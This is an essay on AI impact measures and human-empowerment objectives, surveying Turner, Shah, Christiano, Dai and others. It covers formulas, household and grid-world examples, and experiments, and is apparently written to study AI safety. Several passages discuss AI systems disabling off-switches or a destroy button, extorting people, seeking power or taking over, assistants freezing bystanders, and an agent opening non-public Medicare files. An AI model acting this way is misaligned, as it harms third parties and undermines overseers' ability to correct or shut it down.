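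Turner also thought that the AI's own ability gave better behaviour around an off-switch. In one of his examples, a robot can move between three squares, and each auxiliary goal is to be in one of them. The robot believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. If it disables the switch, then in those 95% of cases all three goals go from unattainable to attainable, which gives a penalty of

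$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.95 \times (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.95$$

Turner divides this by 0.5, the impact he allows, to get 1.9. The robot's task is worth at most 1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The person would have lost only one option, switching the robot off, so a penalty averaged over everything the person can do might barely increase.

The approximation fails when the robot and the family have different abilities. The table assumes that the robot could carry out any of the four projects itself.

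| What the robot does | Average change in what the robot can attain | Average change in what the family can attain |
|---|---|---|
| Locks the storeroom and keeps a key | 0 | −0.5 |
| Moves the flour to a shelf only it can reach | 0 | −0.25 |
| Breaks its own arm and can do none of the projects | −1 | 0 |

AUP would ignore the first two actions and give the third the largest possible penalty.

Changes in what people know are also easy to miss. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of someone changing your password, so that you can't get into your account. An AI that did this and remembered the new password would have lost nothing itself.

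Klassen and colleagues tested such effects in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils and dishes out of two cupboards, cooks and leaves. A human who can't see inside closed cupboards then comes in and looks for each item where it used to be. A robot that considered only its own task put everything in one cupboard, so a human looking for the dishes needed seven extra actions. A human who checked only one cupboard never found them. A second robot took the human into account but assumed the human could see everything. It put all the items in the other cupboard, and a human looking for the utensils needed one extra action. Only a robot that allowed for the human's limited view put each item back in its place, which took the robot four extra actions.

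In another test, the kitchen contained expired food. Leaving a cupboard open would let the human see the food but not the date, so the human would eat it and get sick. Attainable utility wouldn't reflect this harm, because the best plan is still to leave the food alone. Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's behaviour by hand, so the tests show that such harms are possible but not how common they are.

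Armstrong objected more generally that an AI could keep its own measured ability unchanged while a helper acts on its behalf. Turner replied that this is a fault in the current formulas, not in the idea of penalising power, since an AI with a powerful helper has gained power in the ordinary sense. This is a fair defence of the idea, but a designer has to use a formula, and Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple one avoids catastrophe.

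### Considering the next person

The obvious remedy is to measure other people's ability after all. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, study an agent that finishes its task and leaves the environment to others. In the state $s'$ where it finishes, its reward is

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V) \, V(s')$$

and before that it receives only the first term. $r_1$ is the reward for its own task. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the total reward that somebody can expect from state $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability attached to it. The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

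The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with one that uses the same formula but evaluates future tasks by what the acting agent could do. In a kitchen scenario where the acting agent and the next one had the same abilities, an agent that ignored others left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients, while agents using either method avoided this. When the next agent had different abilities, the method based on the acting agent's abilities sometimes did worse. This is direct evidence that an agent's own ability can be a poor substitute for others', although the kitchen was simple and the agent knew what the next one would want.

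The formula does not specify whether the value functions represent several people or several things that one person might want. A one-in-four chance that the next person wants to bake therefore counts the same as one person in four wanting to bake. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about what one person wants, but with four people it lets a gain for one make up for a loss to another.

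Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer other ways to combine the value functions. The agent can consider only the lowest value, or it can take the lower of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$ for each function, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so that it gets no credit for improvements. These two rules and the average use the same information about what everybody can do, but they can lead to different choices. In one example, several agents will each want to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. With the average, it moves the doll closer to most of them. With the lowest value, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. With no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

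The agent can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner a coefficient of 0, it crosses the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, even though it loses 50 points by doing so, because the 20 points the owner would lose when the third agent crosses count as 200. The fence forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

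A test with two agents working at the same time shows the effect of the coefficients. Each agent has to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. Each step subtracts a point, and the second agent loses a further 100 if it can't finish.

| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$, with $\alpha_1 = 1$) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
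| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough. Returning it is close to what people mean by common courtesy, and almost any view of fairness would support it. In the change at a weight of 1, by contrast, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, and the total stays the same. One of them has to wait for the key, and the total gives no reason to favor either agent.

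Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are hard to set because agents may receive rewards on very different scales. Doubling all of the second agent's rewards has the same effect on the first agent as doubling the second agent's coefficient. The problem of units that arose between one family's goals also arises between people. The method also needs a realistic distribution of value functions, and they leave open how to get one.

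### A bystander in the way

Empowerment can be calculated without value functions, since it measures how much people's actions affect what happens next. But an AI can raise one person's empowerment by lowering somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens in a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, get a point, and receive a new goal elsewhere. An assistant moves the boxes that block their way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal, and neither objective included the bystander.

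Like Song and colleagues, they used effective empowerment, which they estimated from how much a person's next move reveals about where that person will be three steps later. The assistant's effect on the bystander is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over the whole run, with later steps counting for less. $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an assistant that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and found these rates of disempowerment:

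| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is not statistically significant in the first two rows. In the last two it is large, and the assistant that had no information about the user's goal did less damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96% arises because an assistant working towards the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant has less to gain from freezing anyone, they suggest, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

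They also watched what the assistants did in the layouts with the most disempowerment. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there.

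Whether the assistant counts as disempowering the trapped bystander depends on the baseline. An assistant that left the box alone did no more harm than one that was switched off. It counts as disempowering the bystander only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Using a random assistant as the baseline therefore treats failing to help as a harm, which is an ethical judgement. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost something, not how much they lost. They come from small artificial layouts and are not estimates for a home or an office.

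The natural correction is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all of them, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. The sum gave both people equal weight, but Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Someone who buys an assistant may reasonably expect it to put them first, and a neighbour may reasonably object to that priority.

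### Adding people up

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to answer the question of weights explicitly. They want an AI to increase human power without any beliefs about what people's actual goals are. For each person $h$, they add up how well that person can achieve each possible goal $g$:

$$X_h(s) = \sum_{g} V_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

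$V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person achieves the goal $g$, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is $\log_2 X_h$, so someone who can be sure of achieving any one of four goals has $X_h = 4$ and 2 bits of power. The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so a combination lock that nobody can open counts as a loss of power.

The exponent $\zeta$ is the first ethical choice. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 so that the AI prefers to give people reliable options. Two certain outcomes then give $X_h = 2$, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes reachable with probability 1/2 each, gives $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. For our household, treated as one person, breaking the vase leaves three certain goals, or 1.58 bits. Locking the storeroom halves all four values, which leaves $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, or 0 bits. If $\zeta$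 were 1, locking the storeroom would leave 1 bit.

To combine people, they give the AI the reward

$$U_r(s) = -\left( \sum_{h} X_h(s)^{-\xi} \right)^{\eta}$$

at each moment. Exchanging two people's positions doesn't change the result, so nobody counts for more because of who they are. With a positive $\xi$, moving a bit of power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total, provided that it doesn't reverse their order. With $\eta$ above 1, the AI also avoids making people powerful at one time at the expense of another.

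Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1 to protect a person's last choice. Suppose that two people have two certain options each, so the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If the AI takes one option from the first person, that person's term rises to 1. Giving the second person more options lowers the second term towards 0 but never to 0, so the sum stays above 1 and no number of new options makes up for the loss.

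This protection works only against gains to a single other person. If there are three people with two options each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's last choice and giving the other two five options each lowers it to $1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4$, so the AI would do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by Heitzig and Potham, gives the general rule that no gain to $k$ other people who start with two options each can make up for the loss if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. To protect one person against 1,000 others, $\xi$ must be about 10.

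The later paper also derives much of the formula from axioms. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged, so the total measures disempowerment more than power. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that each individual has some minimal rights. The axioms fix the shape of the formula but leave open several parameters, which they describe as normative.

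Measuring human power instead of the AI's also removes a check on the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to let people pause it in most cases, but usually to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also think it might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. AUP penalises both disabling the button and gaining power because it measures the AI's own ability. A designer worried about both harm to people and an AI escaping control may therefore need to measure both human ability and the AI's.

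In Heitzig and Potham's one experiment, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a human could get through. It did this in all five training runs without any information about where the human wanted to go. The experiment included only one human, so it didn't test any of the choices about how to combine different people's abilities. Heitzig and Potham also leave open who would count as human in very large settings.

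Those choices can reverse whether breaking the vase or locking the storeroom counts as worse. Suppose each of the four projects belongs to a different person, and each person can also go for a walk, which needs nothing from the house. Everyone then starts with $X_h = 2$. Breaking the vase leaves its owner with 1 and the others with 2. Locking the storeroom leaves everyone with $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The table gives the sum $\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}$ just after each action, where a higher number is worse.

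| Aversion to inequality ($\xi$) | Breaks the vase | Locks the storeroom | Worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.20 | Locking the storeroom |
| 6 | 1.047 | 1.049 | Locking the storeroom, barely |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.84 | Breaking the vase |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | Breaking the vase |

For any given action, each person's power afterwards is the same in every row. The order depends on how large a loss to one person is acceptable to spare the other three a smaller loss, and no measure of a single person's power can determine that.

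## Arguments that ability is not all that matters

A measure of impact based on ability can still miss some harms, even if its designer has settled whose ability counts and how to add it up. Someone who suffers terribly for a minute and then recovers can do as much afterwards as before, and so can someone whose private letters a stranger has read.

Turner makes three claims that these cases could be tested against: that all impact on an agent is change in attainable utility, that objective impact is change in power, and that limiting an AI's power is enough to prevent catastrophe. Distant torture doesn't contradict the first two, which are definitions, since Turner himself uses Iniron as an example of value impact and never equated value impact with power. But it is a problem for the third if an AI could cause the torture without gaining any power.

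### Bad news and lost ability

Turner explains attainable utility as an "ability to get what we want", but it also includes luck. We can split it into two parts:

$$V_r(s) = V_r^{\varnothing}(s) + \left[\,V_r(s) - V_r^{\varnothing}(s)\,\right]$$

Here $V_r^{\varnothing}(s)$ is the value someone with goal $r$ can expect if they do nothing. The bracketed term is the difference they can make by acting as well as possible, which is closer to what "ability" usually means.

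Suppose a woman plans to bake bread, which is worth 1 to her. Torture on Iniron would be worth −10 to her, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is happening, so her expected utility is −0.1 if she does nothing and 0.9 if she bakes. Then she learns that the torture is real, and the two figures become −10 and −9. Her attainable utility has fallen by 9.9, but she can still make a difference of 1 by baking.

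In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Slider, who gave the taxi driver example, applied this distinction to the exploding sun. Slider said that if nobody could do anything about it and the world stopped one day, life would go on as usual until then. Turner replied that getting to "win less" is what he means by impact. This fits his definition, but it means that a person can be heavily impacted without losing any ability in the ordinary sense.

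The difference matters more once we average over many goals. For every goal that torture on Iniron harms, a full list of goals contains an opposite one that it helps. If the two have equal weight, the changes cancel and power stays the same. The preservation penalty (AUP) takes absolute values, so the changes don't cancel, and an AI that caused the torture would incur a penalty. But this works only if the designer's list includes a goal about torture, and the household's list of four projects doesn't. The designer could add "nobody is tortured", but if the list is meant to be neutral, there is just as much reason to add "nobody moves the gravel". With equal weights, the robot would then get the same penalty for scattering stones as for torture.

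An asteroid strike would also achieve some goals that consist of preventing something. One of Turner's readers pointed out that it would prevent torture, along with almost everything else that people want to prevent. If someone's only goal were that nobody suffers, everybody's death would achieve it. Turner answered that outcomes can count as catastrophes without each being the worst possible. That is fair, but the reader's example still means that the asteroid isn't bad for every goal, or even for every human goal.

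### Brief suffering

After Turner published a list of requirements for impact measures, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, questioned Turner's claim that people don't have goals that one event can permanently ruin. Dai suggested that we might have such a goal: never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation.

Turner agreed that impact measures do nothing to prevent suffering in minds that an AI simulates while it is thinking, partly because the mathematics treats the agent's reasoning as separate from the world it acts on. He regarded this as a unique kind of catastrophe that he hadn't meant to cover. But he doubted that our goal is for extreme suffering never to happen, because it has already happened many times and we still want there to be less of it.

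Turner seems right that we aren't aiming for zero suffering. But someone who wants as little suffering as possible also loses something with each new instance and may never get it back. Suppose an AI makes a million simulated people suffer for an hour and then deletes them. By one person's values, this is a loss of 1,000, and everything that person can still achieve is worth 100, as it was before. Turner's test is whether we can recover from what the AI did. This person has recovered in the sense that they can do as much as before, but nothing they do can make up for the loss.

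Dai also worried that extortion might be the lowest-impact way for an AI to achieve some goal. The AI might threaten to create suffering unless people did what it wanted, and carrying out the threat on a computer might take less physical activity than an ordinary task. Turner disagreed, because an AI that extorts anything useful gains power, which the penalty discourages. He also expected people to switch off an AI that threatened them, and the AI would have to count that as a change in what it can attain. Dai replied that the AI might threaten people who couldn't switch it off and demand that they tell no one.

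Turner then said that preventing temporary harms would be a bonus, not the measure's main purpose. This surprised Dai, since people usually present impact measures as a way to avoid side effects, and a temporary harm is still a side effect. The exchange showed that Turner's aim was narrower, more than that his theory was mistaken. He wanted a safeguard against losing the future, which can still allow things most people would consider atrocities.

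### Opened files and swapped opponents

A breach of privacy needn't involve suffering. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. We can use this incident to test impact measures, though it played no part in the debate about them. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the files describes a patient's illness, and that the agent reads it and passes nothing on.

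After an agent reads a patient's private records, the patient can still see a doctor, claim a refund and do everything else that was possible the day before. If the contents reached an employer, the patient might lose a job, and attainable utility would reflect that. But many people would object to the reading itself. AUP might penalise the agent for learning something useful, but that gain would disappear if the agent deleted what it had read, and people would still object.

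A defender of ability could count control over who reads a file as an ability. In the household, we could add a fifth goal, that nobody outside the family reads the family's letters. If the robot reads them, this goal falls from 1 to 0 and the others don't change, so the average absolute change is 0.2. This penalty is sensible, but a single reading makes the goal permanently unattainable, and Turner replied to Dai that people don't have goals like that. A neutral list would also have to treat "nobody ever counts the stones in the yard" the same way. So the designer can describe a breach of privacy as a loss of ability only after deciding that privacy matters.

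Deception causes a similar problem when the designer defines goals by what an agent observes, as Turner did in 2018. One commenter imagined a player who is playing Go online against a friend and secretly replaces the friend with a simple program that plays under the friend's name. The player can no longer win a game against the friend. But if the goal is to see a winning sequence of moves on the screen, the player can still achieve it just as well, so the measured impact is zero. Turner objected that this goal didn't depend on who the opponent was even before the swap. The commenter replied that a goal that included the displayed name would fail in the same way, because the name was no longer reliable. Turner accepted that the example needed fixing and said a change to the formula should fix it.

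### Safe, useful and neutral

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in his exchanges with Turner that no measure can at once be value-neutral, prevent every catastrophe and let an AI do useful work. Unlike the examples of suffering and privacy, his argument applies to all value-neutral measures, not only those based on ability.

One argument uses the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Most people regarded this as an impressive result in a board game. But if people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An impact measure that contains no information about values can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to either forbid AlphaGo in both or allow it in both.

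Shah argued informally, but we can write the argument out. Let $W$ be the set of all the values that could turn out to be ours. Let $C_w$ be the set of plans that are catastrophes according to values $w$, and let $F$ be the set of plans that the measure forbids. Because the measure is neutral, $F$ is the same whatever our values are. To prevent every catastrophe whichever values are ours, it must satisfy

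$$\bigcup_{w \in W} C_w \subseteq F$$

If $W$ contains every possible set of values, then every useful plan is a catastrophe under some $w$ in $W$, so the measure rules out every useful plan.

It is easy to satisfy any two of the three conditions. Shah described a constant penalty that is safe and neutral but useless. Suppose the task is worth at most 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and every plan except doing nothing has a penalty of 2. The best the AI can get by acting is −1, so it never acts. Shah found that this penalty met every requirement on Turner's list except that an impact measure should capture a natural concept. He thought even that exception was debatable, because "anything other than inaction has an impact" is quite a natural idea. He wanted the list to require that the AI can do things. A penalty of 0 for everything is neutral and useful but prevents nothing, and a complete and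 correct list of what we value would be safe and useful but not neutral.

"I certainly haven't proven this claim," Shah wrote. He believed it, but didn't think his argument was strong enough that everyone should. Turner warned that claims about all possible measures are risky, since it is hard to distinguish "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He thought that similar beliefs had already held back research on impact. Shah then restated his view, saying that anyone who proposes a neutral measure should explain why his argument doesn't apply to it.

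They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Turner asked for a terrible scenario with low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. Shah answered that the lack of a counterexample wouldn't reassure him, because he had usually tried and failed to find one himself before he started worrying. He wanted an argument that covered all cases. That standard is reasonable for a safeguard against a very capable AI, which could find cases neither of them had thought of, but it is too high for a household robot.

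Shah offered one practical test, which was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claimed that AUP couldn't do this with low impact. If AUP's designer relaxed the penalty enough to permit it, then for some goal the same penalty would also permit a catastrophe. Part of Shah's reason was that a good design might help people build a dangerous AI later.

### Values that enter through the off-switch

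Turner thought that AUP would respond to human values even without having them programmed in. An action that would make people switch the AI off changes what the AI can attain, so AUP penalizes it. An AI that predicts people's reactions therefore has a reason to avoid what they would disapprove of.

Shah liked this feature but thought it undermined the claim of neutrality. Turner himself had warned that a measure based substantially on learning people's values would fail when the learning failed. Shah argued that the more AUP relied on approval, the more it became a way of learning values rather than an impact measure. Turner replied that AUP does not need value learning as an input.

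Both descriptions are accurate. The formula contains no information about values, so it is value-neutral in the sense used here. But the AI must predict which actions would upset people enough to switch it off, and that prediction is information about values. A wrong prediction produces a wrong penalty. The mechanism also works only for harms that people notice while they can still switch the AI off, so it gives little protection to a patient who never learns that someone opened their file.

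Approval can also discourage an action but can't make the AI help. Shah gave the example of an approaching asteroid. The AI may know that we want it to stop the asteroid, but the impact penalty could still prevent it from doing so.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's main answer to Shah was that our values aren't the kind that would make AlphaGo's victory a catastrophe. An AI could beat us at Go and leave us able to win again, if only by switching it off. If one defeat could ruin human goals forever, he argued, then learning of any such defeat in the past would partly ruin the universe for us. He thought real catastrophes take away our ability to pursue many different goals, while we can recover from less harmful events.

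He later developed this into the catastrophic convergence conjecture, under which an AI whose goal conflicts with ours tends to cause a catastrophe because it has a reason to seek power. He was 70% confident in the conjecture. He defined a catastrophe as something that destroys our ability to get what we want. It is an objective catastrophe if it destroys that ability for many kinds of agent, as an asteroid strike would.

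Turner derives the conjecture from two assumptions. The first is that people can still expect the future to go reasonably well by their own standards as long as they keep control of it. The second is that an AI will realistically take control from people only to gain power for its own goal, unless that goal is to harm them. He lists exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war.

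The word "because" in the conjecture implies less than it may seem to. Power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe, yet removing it might not make an AI safe. One reader compared the conjecture to the statement that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, which is true even though people who arrived with oxygen would die anyway. The reader suggested a stronger version, which Turner seemed to intend: if the best plan for a goal that isn't malicious is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason.

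Another reader asked what would happen if an AI tried to avoid objective catastrophes while pursuing its own goal. Such an AI would still have a reason to take control from humans, since a takeover would be terrible for humans without harming every other kind of agent. Turner replied that he found "objective catastrophe" a helpful concept but wasn't proposing it as a target. He proposes targeting the AI's own power, which a takeover would increase.

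Marklund and colleagues reach a conclusion close to the conjecture. They argue that once an AI's capabilities are sufficiently advanced, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to be catastrophic. They also distinguish catastrophe from recoverable harm, noting that most published examples of AI systems exploiting a badly specified objective are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. But they start from the complexity of human preferences, while Turner starts from the incentive to gain power. Their result is therefore evidence that imperfect goals are dangerous, but not by itself evidence for Turner's explanation, which a penalty on power relies on.

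Thorstad disputes this explanation in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and applies them to Turner's model and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. If he is right, we have less reason to expect AI systems to seek power. A takeover would then be less likely, but a larger share of the remaining danger would come from harms that a penalty on power doesn't address.

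### From all possible values to values like ours

Turner accepts that anything could be a catastrophe for some goal. If an agent values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, tying a shoe destroys everything it could value. He replies to Shah that we can ignore such agents because we are not like them. In the notation above, he narrows $W$ from all possible values to those that resemble ours. A useful plan may then be harmless under every value left in $W$, and the argument no longer shows that the measure must forbid it.

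This is a good reply, but it uses information about our values, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose an AI has ten possible plans, and any of them could be a catastrophe depending on our values. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to divide the plans into catastrophes and everything else, so finding the right division takes 10 bits of information. Suppose also that only plans which destroy our ability to pursue many goals can be catastrophes, and that three of the ten do this. Only $2^3 = 8$ divisions remain. The restriction has supplied 7 bits, one for each plan that the AI may now carry out. The other 3 bits are unnecessary because the measure forbids all three dangerous plans.

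Shah is right that the AI can't safely do anything useful until somebody has established that the action isn't catastrophic by our values. But Turner can establish this with one short rule, which would work however many plans the AI considers. A designer using it still wouldn't need to know whether the family loved its vase. In Arbital's terms, the rule might be the simple core that a list of bad effects lacks.

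The rule has to be true of people, though, and Turner gave several reasons to believe it is. Much of what we care about seems to add up over time and space, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop us from making things better in another. We also have many sources of value, and we often care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. He imagined a mind that has all of our values except the dislike of boredom, and so replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Turner responded that values may be easy to get wrong when somebody writes them into a machine, but people who still have resources and control can pursue their values without writing them down.

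Turner also considered an event that might seem catastrophic only for humans, a trauma so severe that it leaves them, and nobody else, unable to get what they want. He argued that it would damage their psychology and not only their values, since they would also be worse at surviving or at building red cubes. The event therefore fits his account, because it reduces their power.

One reader thought values and ability might be more closely linked. According to self-determination theory in psychology, people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relationships with others, and meeting any of these tends to make a person more able to do things. Even disliking boredom may help, because someone stuck in a loop can't prepare for danger. Turner found this intriguing and thought evolution probably selected some of our values because they help us stay capable. But a value can outlast the reason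 it evolved. Our taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors survive, and we still enjoy sugar even when it makes us ill.

Another reader objected that past events do partly ruin the universe for many people, who regret the Holocaust so deeply that no later improvement may outweigh it, even though they still want to improve the future. Turner's argument excludes goals for which one event can destroy all value, but in this example the event destroys much of the value and not all of it. People also hold that some acts are wrong whatever happens next, and a person who breaks a solemn promise can't undo having broken it. The rule therefore seems true of most events, and probably of most human goals, but false of some of the things people consider most serious.

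A designer also has to decide how many goals count as "many" and how much ability people must lose before it counts as destroyed. These thresholds hardly matter for extinction, but matter a lot if the measure is also supposed to prevent an AI from abolishing elections or making a country dependent on a single company.

### Measures that use some preferences

Krakovna agreed with Shah and didn't think a useful measure had to be value-neutral. In her AXRP interview, she described research on side effects as a minimal kind of value alignment. It may be hard to specify what people want, but easier to capture a general rule about what they don't want.

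She expected human preferences to enter through the description of the world more than through the weights on options. She thought the description should be as coarse as possible while still including every difference that people care about. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if somebody prefers green, but not record the position of each molecule. She hoped that a household assistant would learn suitable features while being trained to do tasks for people, and that a designer could then define the measure over those features. She hadn't tried this and wasn't sure how practical it was. She thought that if it worked, a good enough description might make the weights unnecessary.

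This would deal well with the gravel, which would have no place in the description, and with the widow's bucket, which could have a large weight. It wouldn't deal with brief suffering. Krakovna's explanation of why side effects matter is that someone may want to do something else in the same environment later. If nobody were going to use the room again, she said, it wouldn't matter whether the vase broke. Her general formula compares the values $V_x$ of future goals after the agent's action with their values in the baseline. If the AI causes an hour of agony that leaves no trace, and every $V_x$ is the same afterwards, then

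$$\sum_x w_x \, f(0) = 0$$

whatever weights the designer chooses, because $f(0)$ is 0 when nothing has changed.

To penalise the agony, the designer could make the description record everything that has happened and add goals about the past, or subtract something for suffering when it occurs. Either way, someone has to identify suffering as the thing to record or subtract, which is part of the work that an impact measure was meant to avoid. A penalty for suffering, a few rules about privacy and consent, and a measure of lost ability might work better together than any of them alone. That list of values would still be much shorter than a full account of what people want.

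### Losing control gradually

Paul Christiano's objection differs because the harm he describes is a loss of ability, but he doubted that limiting an AI's impact would prevent it. He thought the most likely bad outcome was that increasingly powerful AI would make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had little idea what was going on. They would have to rely on AI to get anything done, and so would give up the ability to choose their future. He expected this to take months or years, without any single AI having a far larger impact than its designers intended.

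Christiano compared this with what we want AI to do. AI might help us negotiate agreements on dangerous technology, build better-aligned AI, and improve our institutions. These uses would also change the world enormously. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible situations involve more objective impact than the intended behaviour, and it is hard to find one. A limit on objective impact might rule out this help before it was strict enough to prevent the drift.

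Turner replied that a limit on each AI would still slow things down. He wanted a measure under which several AIs acting together could never have more impact than the sum of their individual allowances. But this guarantee gives little protection when there are many AIs. Suppose each of 100 systems is allowed to reduce people's ability by 1% of whatever remains. Together they could remove $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of it, which is well within the combined allowance of 100%.

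Even a direct measure of human ability might miss people's dependence on AI. Suppose that people can achieve five times as much as before with help from AI, but only half as much without it. The measure would show a large gain if its designer assumed the help would continue, but a loss if the designer assumed it could stop or come to serve somebody else. The right assumption depends on who controls the AI and whether people could take that control back, and neither a count of options nor an average over goals includes these factors unless the designer adds them.

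Christiano did see one situation in which low objective impact would be what we need. People might know how to build an AI that could transform the world quickly, all agree not to, and worry mainly about doing it by accident. He thought this was coherent but quite unlikely. Turner hoped that low-impact AIs could also answer technical questions and help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem, though he admitted that using the answers wouldn't automatically be low-impact. He later listed Christiano's worry among the reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures, and added that the first developer to weaken or drop the penalty could undo everyone else's restraint.

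Christiano and Turner still agree about much of what is at stake. Christiano has written that catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue, on our behalf, instrumental goals that are useful for a broad range of values, such as gaining resources. This is close to Turner's view that people who keep their power can look after their own values. But an AI that gains resources on our behalf has a large impact, and may well gain power itself in the process. Turner's conjecture leaves out the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems, so it doesn't settle whether limiting each AI's power would keep people in control.

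## Experiments: how well measures without human values avoid damage

Shah and Turner were arguing mostly about AI systems far more capable than any they could test, but the experiments use much simpler agents. A designer gives an agent a reward that leaves out something people care about, adds an impact penalty that also leaves it out, and checks whether the agent still damages it.

### The box in the corner

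Most of the tests take place in grid worlds. In one by Krakovna and colleagues, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box gets stuck permanently, but it can take a slightly longer route that pushes the box to the right and leaves it movable.

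An agent with no penalty took the short route, and so did an agent penalized only for how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore got the maximum penalty, and the agent had no reason to prefer the longer one. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route. Both measures gave a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any arrangement with the box somewhere else.

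Krakovna and colleagues also tested the penalties on the two conveyor-belt examples, with the sushi and the vase.

| Penalty (discounted for delay) | Leaves the box movable | Leaves the sushi to the customer | Keeps the vase off the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Difficulty of getting back to the baseline, one idle step as baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, starting state as baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
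| Relative reachability, doing nothing from the start as baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, one idle step as baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one idle step as baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent with no penalty did well in two of these tests, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted. These two tests check whether a penalty itself causes damage, and several penalties did. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage that the agent would otherwise have done.

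### Thirty random goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five grid worlds. For each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary goals. Each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so none was specifically about crates or people. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the damage being tested, the researchers subtracted 2 points from a score the agent never saw.

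| What counts as damage | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
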